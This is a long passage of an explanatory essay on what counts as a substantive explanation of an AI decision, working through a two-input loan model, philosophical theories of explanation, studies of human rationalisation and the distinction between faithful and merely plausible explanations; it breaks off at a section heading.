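# What counts as a substantive explanation of an AI system's decision

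## The decision, the question and a small example

An explanation of a decision is an account of what produced it. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, and those people often want to know the reasons. The research field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for answering them, and lawmakers in several countries have given some of them a right to an answer. That answer may still be empty, or convincing but false. A substantive explanation has to match how the system reached its result and give the recipient something to check.

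There is wider agreement that explanations matter than on what they are. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observed that lawyers, regulators, machine-learning specialists and philosophers all endorse explainable AI, but very few of them find out what the others mean by it. A small example helps define the terms.

### A loan model with two inputs

A lender uses a model that receives two facts about each applicant. The first, s, is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not. The second, m, is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years and 0 if not. Version 1 of the model gives a score of 1 when s = 1 and m = 0, and a score of 0 in every other case. In symbols:

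score(s, m) = s × (1 − m)

The lender approves every application that scores 0.5 or more and refuses the rest. Two yes-or-no facts allow four combinations:

| Steady income (s) | Missed payment (m) | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

Assume the four combinations are equally common. The lender then approves one application in four, and the average score is 0.25. One applicant has no steady income and a missed payment (the bottom row). The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

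The rule is too crude for any real lender, but it is useful here because anyone can read it, list every possible input and check a proposed explanation against the table.

### Model, system, version and decision

The formula is the model. The lender's system also includes the form or database that supplies s and m, the threshold of 0.5, and the staff who send the letter or hear a complaint. If the database wrongly shows a missed payment, the lender may refuse someone it meant to approve, even if the model computes its score correctly.

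Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that, for present-day neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the model excludes the "system prompt" (an operator's standing instructions to a language model), the temperature setting (which affects which word the system picks next) and any database the system consults while it runs. EU legislators drew a similar distinction in Recital 97 of the AI Act, available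 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It describes a model as an essential component of a system that becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

Even that boundary is a little narrow for explaining decisions, because people and company rules also help turn an output into a result. One real case involves Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced an agreement resolving its allegations against Earnest, which denied them all (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the allegations and the terms, Earnest assessed applications in three stages and used different models at different times. Two of the stages also applied "knockout rules", fixed conditions that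 led to automatic refusal. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected anyone without at least a green card, before they had filed a full application and without any assessment of their ability to repay. Studying the credit model would not have explained that refusal. Until 2018, underwriters could also in practice override the model's recommendation, and Earnest had no practice for recording these exceptions.

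A decision is one result that one version of a system produced for one case at one time. The version matters because systems change. Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college until 13 September 2017. Two people with identical files, one refused the day before the change and one the day after, might need different explanations.

Changing the version of a language model can have a very large effect on its decisions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined AI models as reviewers of research papers. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rated the same 24 submissions under the same instruction, which gave the usual acceptance rate as about 30%. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the instructions or the client software also shifted a single model's results by up to 25 percentage points.

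A model's name also doesn't identify the version that made a decision. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes how a provider can change what customers get under the same name, either by replacing the model or by altering the safety filters, default settings or infrastructure around it. Neither change is visible in the response. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found such a case when it compared a model's answers in June and August. The weights were nominally fixed, yet one component of the measured bias had halved, another had stayed exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two questions that it used to answer. Ordinary faults can also change a model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a period of poor answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. A useful definition of a model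 version therefore has to include the exact weights, settings, prompts and surrounding code in use when the decision was made. The Earnest agreement partly meets this need by requiring the company to keep an inventory of each model's parameters and dates of active use.

### One decision or the whole model

A question about a model can concern a single output or the model's behaviour in general, and researchers call the corresponding explanations local and global. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a local explanation as reasoning for one specific prediction, and a global one as an account of the model's overall decision-making logic, independent of any specific input. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare a global explanation to explaining how to bake a cake, which one can do without mentioning any particular cake. They point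 out that someone who asks about a decision generally wants the reasons for that outcome. They therefore define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion.

The global explanation of the loan model is that it gives a passing score only to people with a steady income and no missed payment. Local explanations differ from row to row. If an applicant has no steady income, that alone fixes the score at 0, and otherwise the score depends on payment history. The lender could therefore truthfully tell the refused applicant that a clean payment record alone would not have helped, but it would be wrong to infer that the lender ignores payment records. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the same point with a different loan example, whose inputs are income and age. Income may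 be enough to explain one applicant's result yet have little relevance across the whole model, if outcomes depend on how the inputs combine.

In this example the global rule is exact, so every local explanation follows from it. Nobody has the exact rule for a large model in readable form, so people usually use a simplified model that approximates the real one, either everywhere or near a single case. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off among the simplicity of these approximations, their accuracy and the range of cases they cover. An approximation that is accurate near one applicant may mislead about the next, so the person who receives it needs to know where it stops being reliable.

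### Who asks, and what for

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes two uses for the reasons behind a decision. A person who thinks the reasoning is flawed can use them to contest the decision. A person who finds it sound can work out what to change to do better next time, which the research literature calls recourse. These uses require different information. A refused applicant who has never missed a payment needs to learn that the lender's file shows m = 1. An applicant who did miss one already knows that, and needs to know what would get them approved.

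A court, regulator or internal reviewer looks at the decision from outside, often comparing it with others. They may ask whether the lender used a factor it should have ignored, or why two people with similar files got different results. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the second question separately. In their example, a bank may properly rely on income, but if it gives income different weight in apparently similar cases, its decisions become hard to predict or trust. They also note that society does not demand reasons for everything, since producing them takes time and effort. People normally demand reasons when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing of an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one.

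Developers mostly want to know whether the system works and where it breaks. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that researchers often designed XAI methods mainly to help developers inspect their models, or with no specific setting in mind. This may be one reason the output of these methods can be of little use to someone whose application was refused. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists five classes of interested parties, adding the system's users and its deployers, the organisations that put it into service. One person can also need both kinds of explanation at different times. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a doctor who is new to a risk-assessment tool first wants an overview of it, and later wants its reasoning about a particular patient.

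These needs can conflict. Auditors may require formal and rigorous documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. A forty-page validation file may be what a regulator should have, but it would explain very little to the applicant.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation of a decision differs from a justification, which is a reason that would make the decision acceptable. "The lender refused the loan because its model gives a score of 0 to an applicant with no steady income and a missed payment" is an explanation, and it would remain true even if the rule were foolish. "The lender was right to refuse the loan because people in that position often fail to repay" is a justification. This justification, if true, would still be true if the lender had decided by drawing lots.

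Philosophers draw this distinction when they study human action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government may have acted for money, because some ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. In that case, a minister who said the government had acted for the sake of child health would be offering a rationalisation.

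Writers on AI do not always distinguish explanation from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which also details why the decision is right and just. The ICO describes the primary aim of explaining an AI decision as justifying the result to the person affected. This wording is awkward because an organisation that sets out to justify a result will look for good reasons, which may not be the reasons that produced it. It is clearer to treat the two as answers to separate questions, as the computer scientists Biran and McKeown do in a passage that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite. An explanation tells us how the system arrived at the prediction, and a justification tells us why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. The applicant may well want both, but the explanation has to come first, since nobody can judge whether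 the lender's reason was a good one without knowing what it was.

### Three replies to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender replies, "Your application did not meet our criteria." The applicant learns that the lender has a standard and that the application fell short of it. The same reply would be true for all three refused applications in the table, and for nearly every refusal by any lender.

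"The algorithm scored you 0" identifies the part of the system that led to the refusal. The applicant learns that it was the model's score, and that no knockout rule or underwriter intervened. This is useful, but it too is true of every refused row. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the US consumer finance regulator's text of the rule on refusal notices, classes both kinds of reply as insufficient.

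"You had no steady income and a missed payment" is the only one of the three replies that picks out a single row. It identifies the facts about this applicant that went into the score, and the applicant can dispute them with payslips or a bank statement. It leaves open whether both facts were needed for the refusal.

The third reply was easy to write because the whole model fits on one line. Real models have thousands to billions of parameters and take far more inputs than this one. A table of every possible combination of inputs has four rows for two yes-or-no facts, but more than a billion for thirty. Reading the parameters does not help much either, because a single number seldom corresponds to anything like "missed payment", and its effect depends on the others. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe functions with millions of interdependent values, which may well be too complex for a human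 to comprehend.

Earnest's staff faced this difficulty, if the allegations are right. The company used a model to generate reasons for its refusal notices, but the model sometimes produced no specific reason. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, an employee then had to determine the reason for the credit model's refusal "without insight as to why the model declined the application". Employees who declined applications by hand had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu, and when the real reason was missing, they picked another.

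## What an answer to "why this decision?" must do

The best of the three replies to the refused applicant named the missing income and the missed payment. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes an answer like that an explanation. They mostly wrote about thermometers, flagpoles and diseases, but their accounts and the counterexamples to each also apply to a loan refusal.

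### Deriving the refusal from a rule

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. Anyone who knew the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer could have predicted this.

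Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for explaining an event. The event must follow logically from the explanation. The explanation must include a general law that the deduction needs. It must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. Its statements must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only good evidence instead of truth, but then an explanation could be correct for some years and stop being correct when new evidence arrived. They preferred to say that it had never been correct. By the same standard, a lender that sincerely gives a wrong reason has not explained its decision.

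In the loan example, the model's rule takes the place of the law. Version 1 refuses every applicant who has no steady income, and this applicant has none, so version 1 refuses this applicant. A scoring rule that the lender may replace next month is hardly a law of nature, but Woodward points out in *Explanation* that biology, psychology and economics also rely on generalisations that have exceptions or hold only in limited settings.

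A more serious problem is that a deduction can meet all four conditions and still cite irrelevant facts. Woodward takes an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, John Jones takes them regularly, and so John Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. Similarly, version 1 refuses every applicant who has no steady income and owns a bicycle. A letter could correctly derive the refusal from this rule and still mislead the applicant into thinking that selling the bicycle might help.

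Deductions can also run backwards, from effect to cause. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but one can also calculate the height from the shadow. Similarly, anyone who knows the lender's rule can deduce from an approval that the applicant has a steady income, but the approval does not explain the income.

### What would have changed the result

Woodward argues that the bad deductions fail because they don't show what the outcome depends on. Jones, for example, would not have become pregnant without the pills either. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) therefore defines a successful explanation as one that answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

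Those questions need care because two things can vary together without either causing the other. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not cause one. Woodward's test for causation is an intervention, which changes one factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor and is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. Suppose people without a steady income often rent their homes by the week. Weekly renters would then be refused more often, but changing only the tenancy would not change the score, because the model has no input for it.

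The refused applicant, with s = 0 and m = 1, is a hard case for this test:

- Give the applicant a steady income and change nothing else, and the score is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.
- Remove the missed payment and change nothing else, and the score is 0 × (1 − 0) = 0.
- Change both, and the score is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

Changing either fact alone would not have changed the decision, so a careless use of the test would lead to the absurd conclusion that neither contributed to the refusal. Philosophers call it overdetermination when two causes are present and either would have been enough. Woodward knew of the problem and set it aside in the 1997 paper by discussing only general patterns. Someone explaining a single decision can't set it aside, but can solve it by reporting that either fact was enough for a refusal and that only a change in both would have brought an approval.

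### Why this rather than that

A complete pattern of dependence includes more than people want to know when they ask why something happened. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton observes that the spark and the oxygen both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton suggests that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that the right answer depends on the second thing, the "foil". A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. But if other countries had the same drought, it can't explain why India had a famine and they didn't, though a failure to store food might. A good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case.

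This works well for the applicant in the second row of the table, who has a steady income and a missed payment. The missed payment is the only difference between this applicant and an approved one, so it explains the contrast. The applicant in the bottom row differs from every approved applicant in two ways. Lipton lists how to handle more than one difference as one of the questions the account leaves open.

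*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies Lipton's idea to AI and distinguishes two kinds of question. The first compares what happened with an alternative that did not, as in "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" The second compares two real decisions, as in "Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?", and answering it requires facts about both.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, argues that what counts as an explanation depends partly on the asker's situation. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back. "He was hungry" answers only the last question. The situation also determines which kind of cause is relevant. In an example van Fraassen borrows, a doctor attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence,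 a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. A data clerk, an analyst and a manager could likewise give different but true explanations of the loan refusal.

If the situation alone decided what was relevant, though, an astrologer could explain the refusal by the applicant's star sign. Van Fraassen replies that people choose only among factors that science already counts as relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that without such limits almost anything can explain anything, and that with them van Fraassen must accept what he denies, that good explanations have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations. For a loan decision, the limit is that a factor counts only if it helped produce the result. The asker's interests can then determine which of those factors to cite.

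### Six conditions

These accounts do not give an agreed definition of explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reports that philosophers disagree on almost every aspect of the subject, including whether an explanation must be causal and whether it must be true. The following list, drawn from their work, is a provisional and disputed standard for judging answers about AI decisions.

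1. The answer is about this case.
2. It is true of the process that produced the result.
3. It rules out something that the bare result left open.
4. It addresses the contrast the asker has in mind.
5. The asker can understand it.
6. Someone other than the giver can check it.

Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. The lender could reply, "Our file shows no steady income and a missed payment in the last two years, and either one leads to a refusal." This reply meets all six conditions if a reviewer can see the file and the model, but some similar replies do not.

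"We approve only people with a steady income and no missed payment" is true, clear and easy to check, and it distinguishes approvals from refusals. But it is a global explanation, so it would not reveal a false entry in this applicant's file.

An explanation can state a fact about the applicant and still be wrong about the decision. "You owe more than half your yearly income" is specific, easy to understand and may well be true, but an auditor could check it against the model and would find that version 1 has no input for debt. An applicant who paid off their debts because of this explanation would be refused again.

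The lender might instead write, "Your income and payment record together fell short of our requirements." The form asks about nothing else, so the applicant could have worked that out from the refusal, and the reply fits the same three rows of the table. Computer scientists have formally defined this condition, and the definition matters for attribution scores.

A reply can meet every other condition and still answer the wrong question. For example, a loan officer might have approved this applicant a year ago on exactly the same facts, before the lender had a model. If the applicant now asks what changed, "You have no steady income and a missed payment" doesn't answer the question, because both facts were true last year. The answer is that the lender changed its method.

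The answer "s = 0, m = 1, s × (1 − m) = 0 < 0.5" contains everything an analyst needs, but most applicants could not use it.

Finally, if the lender gave the right answer by telephone but let nobody see the file or the model, the applicant couldn't tell it from the false answer about debts, which sounds just as reasonable. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, sees this weakness in official advice about what to change to get a different result. People who receive such advice can decide whether to act on it, but they can't examine it, so they take it on authority. Hempel and Oppenheim asked only that a test be possible in principle. That is enough for a scientific theory, which any laboratory may test, but not for a decision whose evidence is on one company's servers.

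Some philosophers would drop the last three conditions. Taylor describes a view on which an explanation is the same whoever asks for it, and the situation affects only how well people receive it. On that view, contrast and comprehension are matters of good communication. Checking could be dropped too, since an unchecked answer may still be true. But an applicant deciding whether to dispute a refusal needs all three, whether or not they count as conditions on explanation.

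### How much simplification truth allows

Requiring explanations to be true can seem too strict for large models, since people usually explain them with a simplified model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that explanations of black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow, "must be wrong", and that we should stop using such models where the stakes are high. Sullivan replies that science has never insisted on strict truth, because scientists idealise, or deliberately distort their theories.

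Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explainable AI by arguing that a simpler model can give people an adequate understanding of the original without matching it perfectly or computing its results in a similar way. Scientific explanations simplify in a similar way. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, as Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) notes, and people still use it to explain how gases behave. More detail can even make an explanation worse. In Woodward's example of a gas expanding into a larger container, a record of every molecule's path would not explain the final pressure, because almost any other set of paths would have produced the same pressure. A printout of every multiplication inside a neural network would have much the same fault.

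Some simplifications do mislead, however. In the loan model, the simpler rule "approve anyone with a steady income" agrees with version 1 in three of the four rows, including the bottom one. But the applicant in that row would conclude that finding a steady job will bring an approval, when the missed payment would still lead to a refusal. The Cardiff University piece, which defends simplified explanations, likewise argues that leaving out details does no harm unless it changes which intervention the explanation points to.

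The second condition therefore requires an explanation to be true, but not complete. The explanation may leave out most of the process and idealise parts of it, as long as what it implies about how the result depends on the facts is true for this case. This concedes a good deal to Fleisher, but it does not settle how to tell which omissions are harmless. With four rows, one can check directly, but with a large model one can only test the simplification on further cases. For this reason, Sullivan wants the field to judge an idealisation by the norms and practices that govern its limits and proper use, not just by how well it matches the model.

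### The model or the whole system

Pamuk raises a different objection, which is that explanations of this kind are about the wrong thing. Most technical methods deal with how a model turned inputs into an output, and they pass over the choices people made when they designed the system and put it to use. Pamuk lists five things that an authority could be asked to justify:

- why this person received this result;
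- the decision rule;
- the choice of what the system should optimise;
- how, and how well, its makers trained it for that;
- its effects on society.

The usual methods focus on the person's result and the rule. Pamuk, writing about governments, wants officials to focus on the other three, because that is where citizens can hold someone responsible. In one example, software estimates the risk of harm to a child at home. If the authorities told parents what to change to keep their child, the parents would have little choice but to comply, and they still couldn't question the system itself.

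Much of this is right. The lender's staff decided to ask about missed payments, to look back two years, and to refuse people rather than charge them a higher rate. The formula cannot show why. If the applicant asks "why do you refuse people like me rather than charge us more?", the only relevant answer is about those choices, and the fourth condition requires the lender to give it.

Human choices have to pass the same tests as any other cause, though. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would change nobody's result, because every score is 0 or 1. The decision to multiply the two terms mattered more. If the designers had averaged them, so that the score was (s + (1 − m)) / 2, both applicants with only one mark against them would have scored 0.5, and the lender would have approved them. The applicant in the bottom row would still have scored 0.

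An account of the system also cannot replace an account of the case. A lender could defend its goals, its training data and its effect on the town, and a person whose file wrongly records a missed payment would still not know about the error. Pamuk calls the proposed account a justification, and it answers a separate question. An explanation must address the decision that the whole system produced, including any human choices that affected it.

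### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

An explanation can be useful without anyone being owed one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, while Karlan and Kugelberg argue against it. Taylor doubts that there is such a right but adopts Vredenburgh's framing, in which a right exists only if the case for having explanations is strong enough to justify the burden of providing them.

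The case in favour of explanations is that they serve three interests important enough to outweigh the burden of providing them. People have a serious interest in judging whether a decision was fair. They also have an interest in steering their own lives, which includes knowing what they could do to get a different result, or that they can do nothing. Finally, they share an interest in noticing when a system harms society. Much of the debate, including Vredenburgh's contribution, has centred on the second interest.

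Taylor accepts that explanations would serve these interests, but argues that the ones people need are often unavailable. Such explanations would have to identify factors that made a difference to the decision, and it is an open question whether anyone can reliably extract these from complex systems. An explanation that existed only in principle would not help the people affected.

Correctly naming the factor behind a decision is sometimes not enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long loan history. The bank may treat loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may use it only because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably less fair. To judge the decision, the applicant needs to know why the bank uses that factor. But Taylor argues that an automated system has no reasons of its own, and that asking it for them is like asking a cloud why it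 rained. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

Taylor's last premise is that explanations this full would burden companies with far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor concludes that we should judge automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, that is enough to act on, whatever went on inside it. The philosopher Alex London similarly argues that doctors already rely on well-tested treatments that nobody can fully explain.

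The premise about availability is empirical, and it holds for some systems but not others. In the loan model, anyone can find what made the difference. The premise about reasons is weaker than it looks, because people chose the inputs and can say why. Taylor allows that one could reasonably ask a secretive company for its reasons if it became more open. US lenders already have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, so the burden is not new, at least in that field.

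Judging by outcomes can also fail individuals. If the lender's database wrongly shows a missed payment for one person in ten thousand, the approval rates for every group will look normal, so a focus on outcomes would do very little for the person with the wrong entry. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well such a focus would serve the interests that explanations were meant to serve.

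## Explanation and rationalisation

A decision-maker can know a good reason for a decision but make it for another reason. Suppose that, before the lender had a model, a loan officer saw a missed payment on an applicant's form, which the lender's policy accepted as a ground for refusal. But the officer refused the loan because it was almost closing time and an approval would have meant an hour of paperwork. If the officer later cites the missed payment, the fact is true and the reason is acceptable, but the explanation is still a rationalisation, because the officer would have refused the loan and cited something else if there had been no missed payment.

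In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason (the course notes *Davidson's “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* reproduce the passage). To explain the action, we need to know that the person acted *because* of the reason, and we can't learn that from a list of the person's reasons.

Davidson thought that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that people have many reasons for acting as they did but act on only one of them, and that only causation accounts for the difference. According to Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, most philosophers came to agree, although several opponents have since answered the argument without appealing to causes. Capraru defends the causal view on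 other grounds, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. The distinction between explanation and rationalisation needs only Davidson's starting point, that having a reason is different from acting on it.

### How people explain their own choices

The loan officer knew the real reason and hid it, but people can also rationalise in good faith. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that when people explain a judgement, they often work out what would plausibly influence such a judgement and report that, without consulting any memory of how they reached it.

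In a study presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

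Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of their word study. 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

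Nisbett and Bellows tested where such reports come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four points and reported how each detail had influenced them. The researchers measured the true effects by comparing readers who had received different files. They also asked outsiders who had not seen a file to guess how such details would influence someone. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

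| Judgement | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, where most people agree on what should count, and inaccurate for the other judgments. In both cases, the reports closely resembled the guesses of people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report may come from a general theory that happens to fit. They would treat a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

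An explanation of a model's decision should be more accurate than one written from general knowledge without looking at the case. A clerk who knows that lenders dislike missed payments, for example, could write a convincing refusal letter without opening the applicant's file.

Critics of these studies objected to their statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say their studies cannot show that people are never accurate.

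We also can't tell from the word study why any one student gave a particular answer. If the cue raised an answer's frequency from 10% to 20%, about half the students who gave it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been the right explanation for them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual mistaken explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

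People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when reports from interviews afterwards are included. In the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have attracted them to the face they had chosen. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face.

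Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those and the ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people also make up their ordinary explanations. The result does not establish this, because true and false explanations can sound equally confident, but it does mean that a listener could not have used confidence or detail to tell which explanations followed a swap.

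*Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which reviews the earlier experiments, reports that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. Choosing between photographs matters little, so people might have been inattentive or too polite to object. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that follow-up interviews ruled out fear of speaking up. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, people missed at least half.

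### Faithfulness and plausibility

Computer scientists distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced a decision, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. One of their examples is a program that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people have written. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing in this training ties them to what the model did. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case.

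Surveys cannot detect this fault. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how such decisions should be made. If a hundred people read "You owe more than half your yearly income" and "You had no steady income and a missed payment", they might well find the two equally convincing. They would have to inspect version 1, which has no input for debt, to learn that the first is false. A survey can even favour the wrong explanation, because a faithful explanation of a foolish decision will often sound unconvincing.

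Improving people's decisions is not enough to make an explanation substantive. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that influenced a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet every highlight would be false, because the highlighted words and punctuation had no special influence on the model.

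To measure faithfulness, researchers have to compare the explanation with the model. One method gives people an input and an explanation, asks them to predict the model's output, and checks their predictions against the real outputs. People take part, but their opinion of the explanation doesn't count. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
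- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and the loan example gives reason for caution. A program that took the smaller of s and 1 − m would produce the same four scores as version 1 without multiplying. The two inputs also do not affect the score independently, since a missed payment matters only for someone with a steady income.

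Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can usually find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps separately for different kinds of input. For example, the simplified rule "approve anyone with a steady income" misleads the applicant in the bottom row but would not mislead someone with no steady income and no missed payments.

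### Early and late accounts

People often call a rationalisation "post hoc", as if the fault lay in its coming late. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use "post-hoc rationalisation" for any explanation that comes from a separate module or an outside observer, however accurate it is. But when an account appears and whether it is faithful are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

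| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Given with the decision | The refusal letter cites no steady income and a missed payment, and adds that either is enough for a refusal. | The refusal letter cites heavy debts, because a clerk picked the first reason in a menu. |
| Given three months later | An analyst reruns version 1 on the saved file, tries each change and reports the same two facts. | A manager who has never looked at the model blames the applicant's frequent changes of address. |

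If the allegations against Earnest are right, its employees' menu choices are in the same category as the clerk's letter. A language model's stated reasons can be too, even when it writes them before its answer. A credit bureau's account that contradicted the decision it was meant to explain is a real counterpart of the manager's reply.

The manager might also have guessed correctly and cited the income and the missed payment. That reply would be faithful by luck, but it would still be a rationalisation until somebody checked it against the model, because nobody would have grounds to believe it.

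The timing of an explanation still matters as evidence. Sheh and Monteath compare a decision to a single point on a graph, because infinitely many explanations fit the decision just as infinitely many curves pass through the point. In the loan example, a rule has to approve or refuse each of the four combinations of facts, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Eight of them refuse the applicant in the bottom row, as the lender did. Someone who writes an explanation afterwards can choose the most respectable of the eight, for example "We refuse anyone with a missed payment" rather than "We refuse everyone", though both fit the refusal equally well.

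*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) concludes that a record written after the decision may be accurate, but "a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation". This is one reason to make the record at the time of the decision. Another is that memory fades. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps with general theories. Someone who explains a decision later may also know what the complaint is about, and can shape the explanation to answer it.

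Brandes's conclusion holds for a reader who has only the record and the items it cites. If the lender has kept version 1 and the applicant's file, a reviewer can repeat the analyst's test years later and get the same answer. If it has kept neither, the reviewer cannot tell the analyst's true report from the manager's invention.

### The legal rule against late reasons

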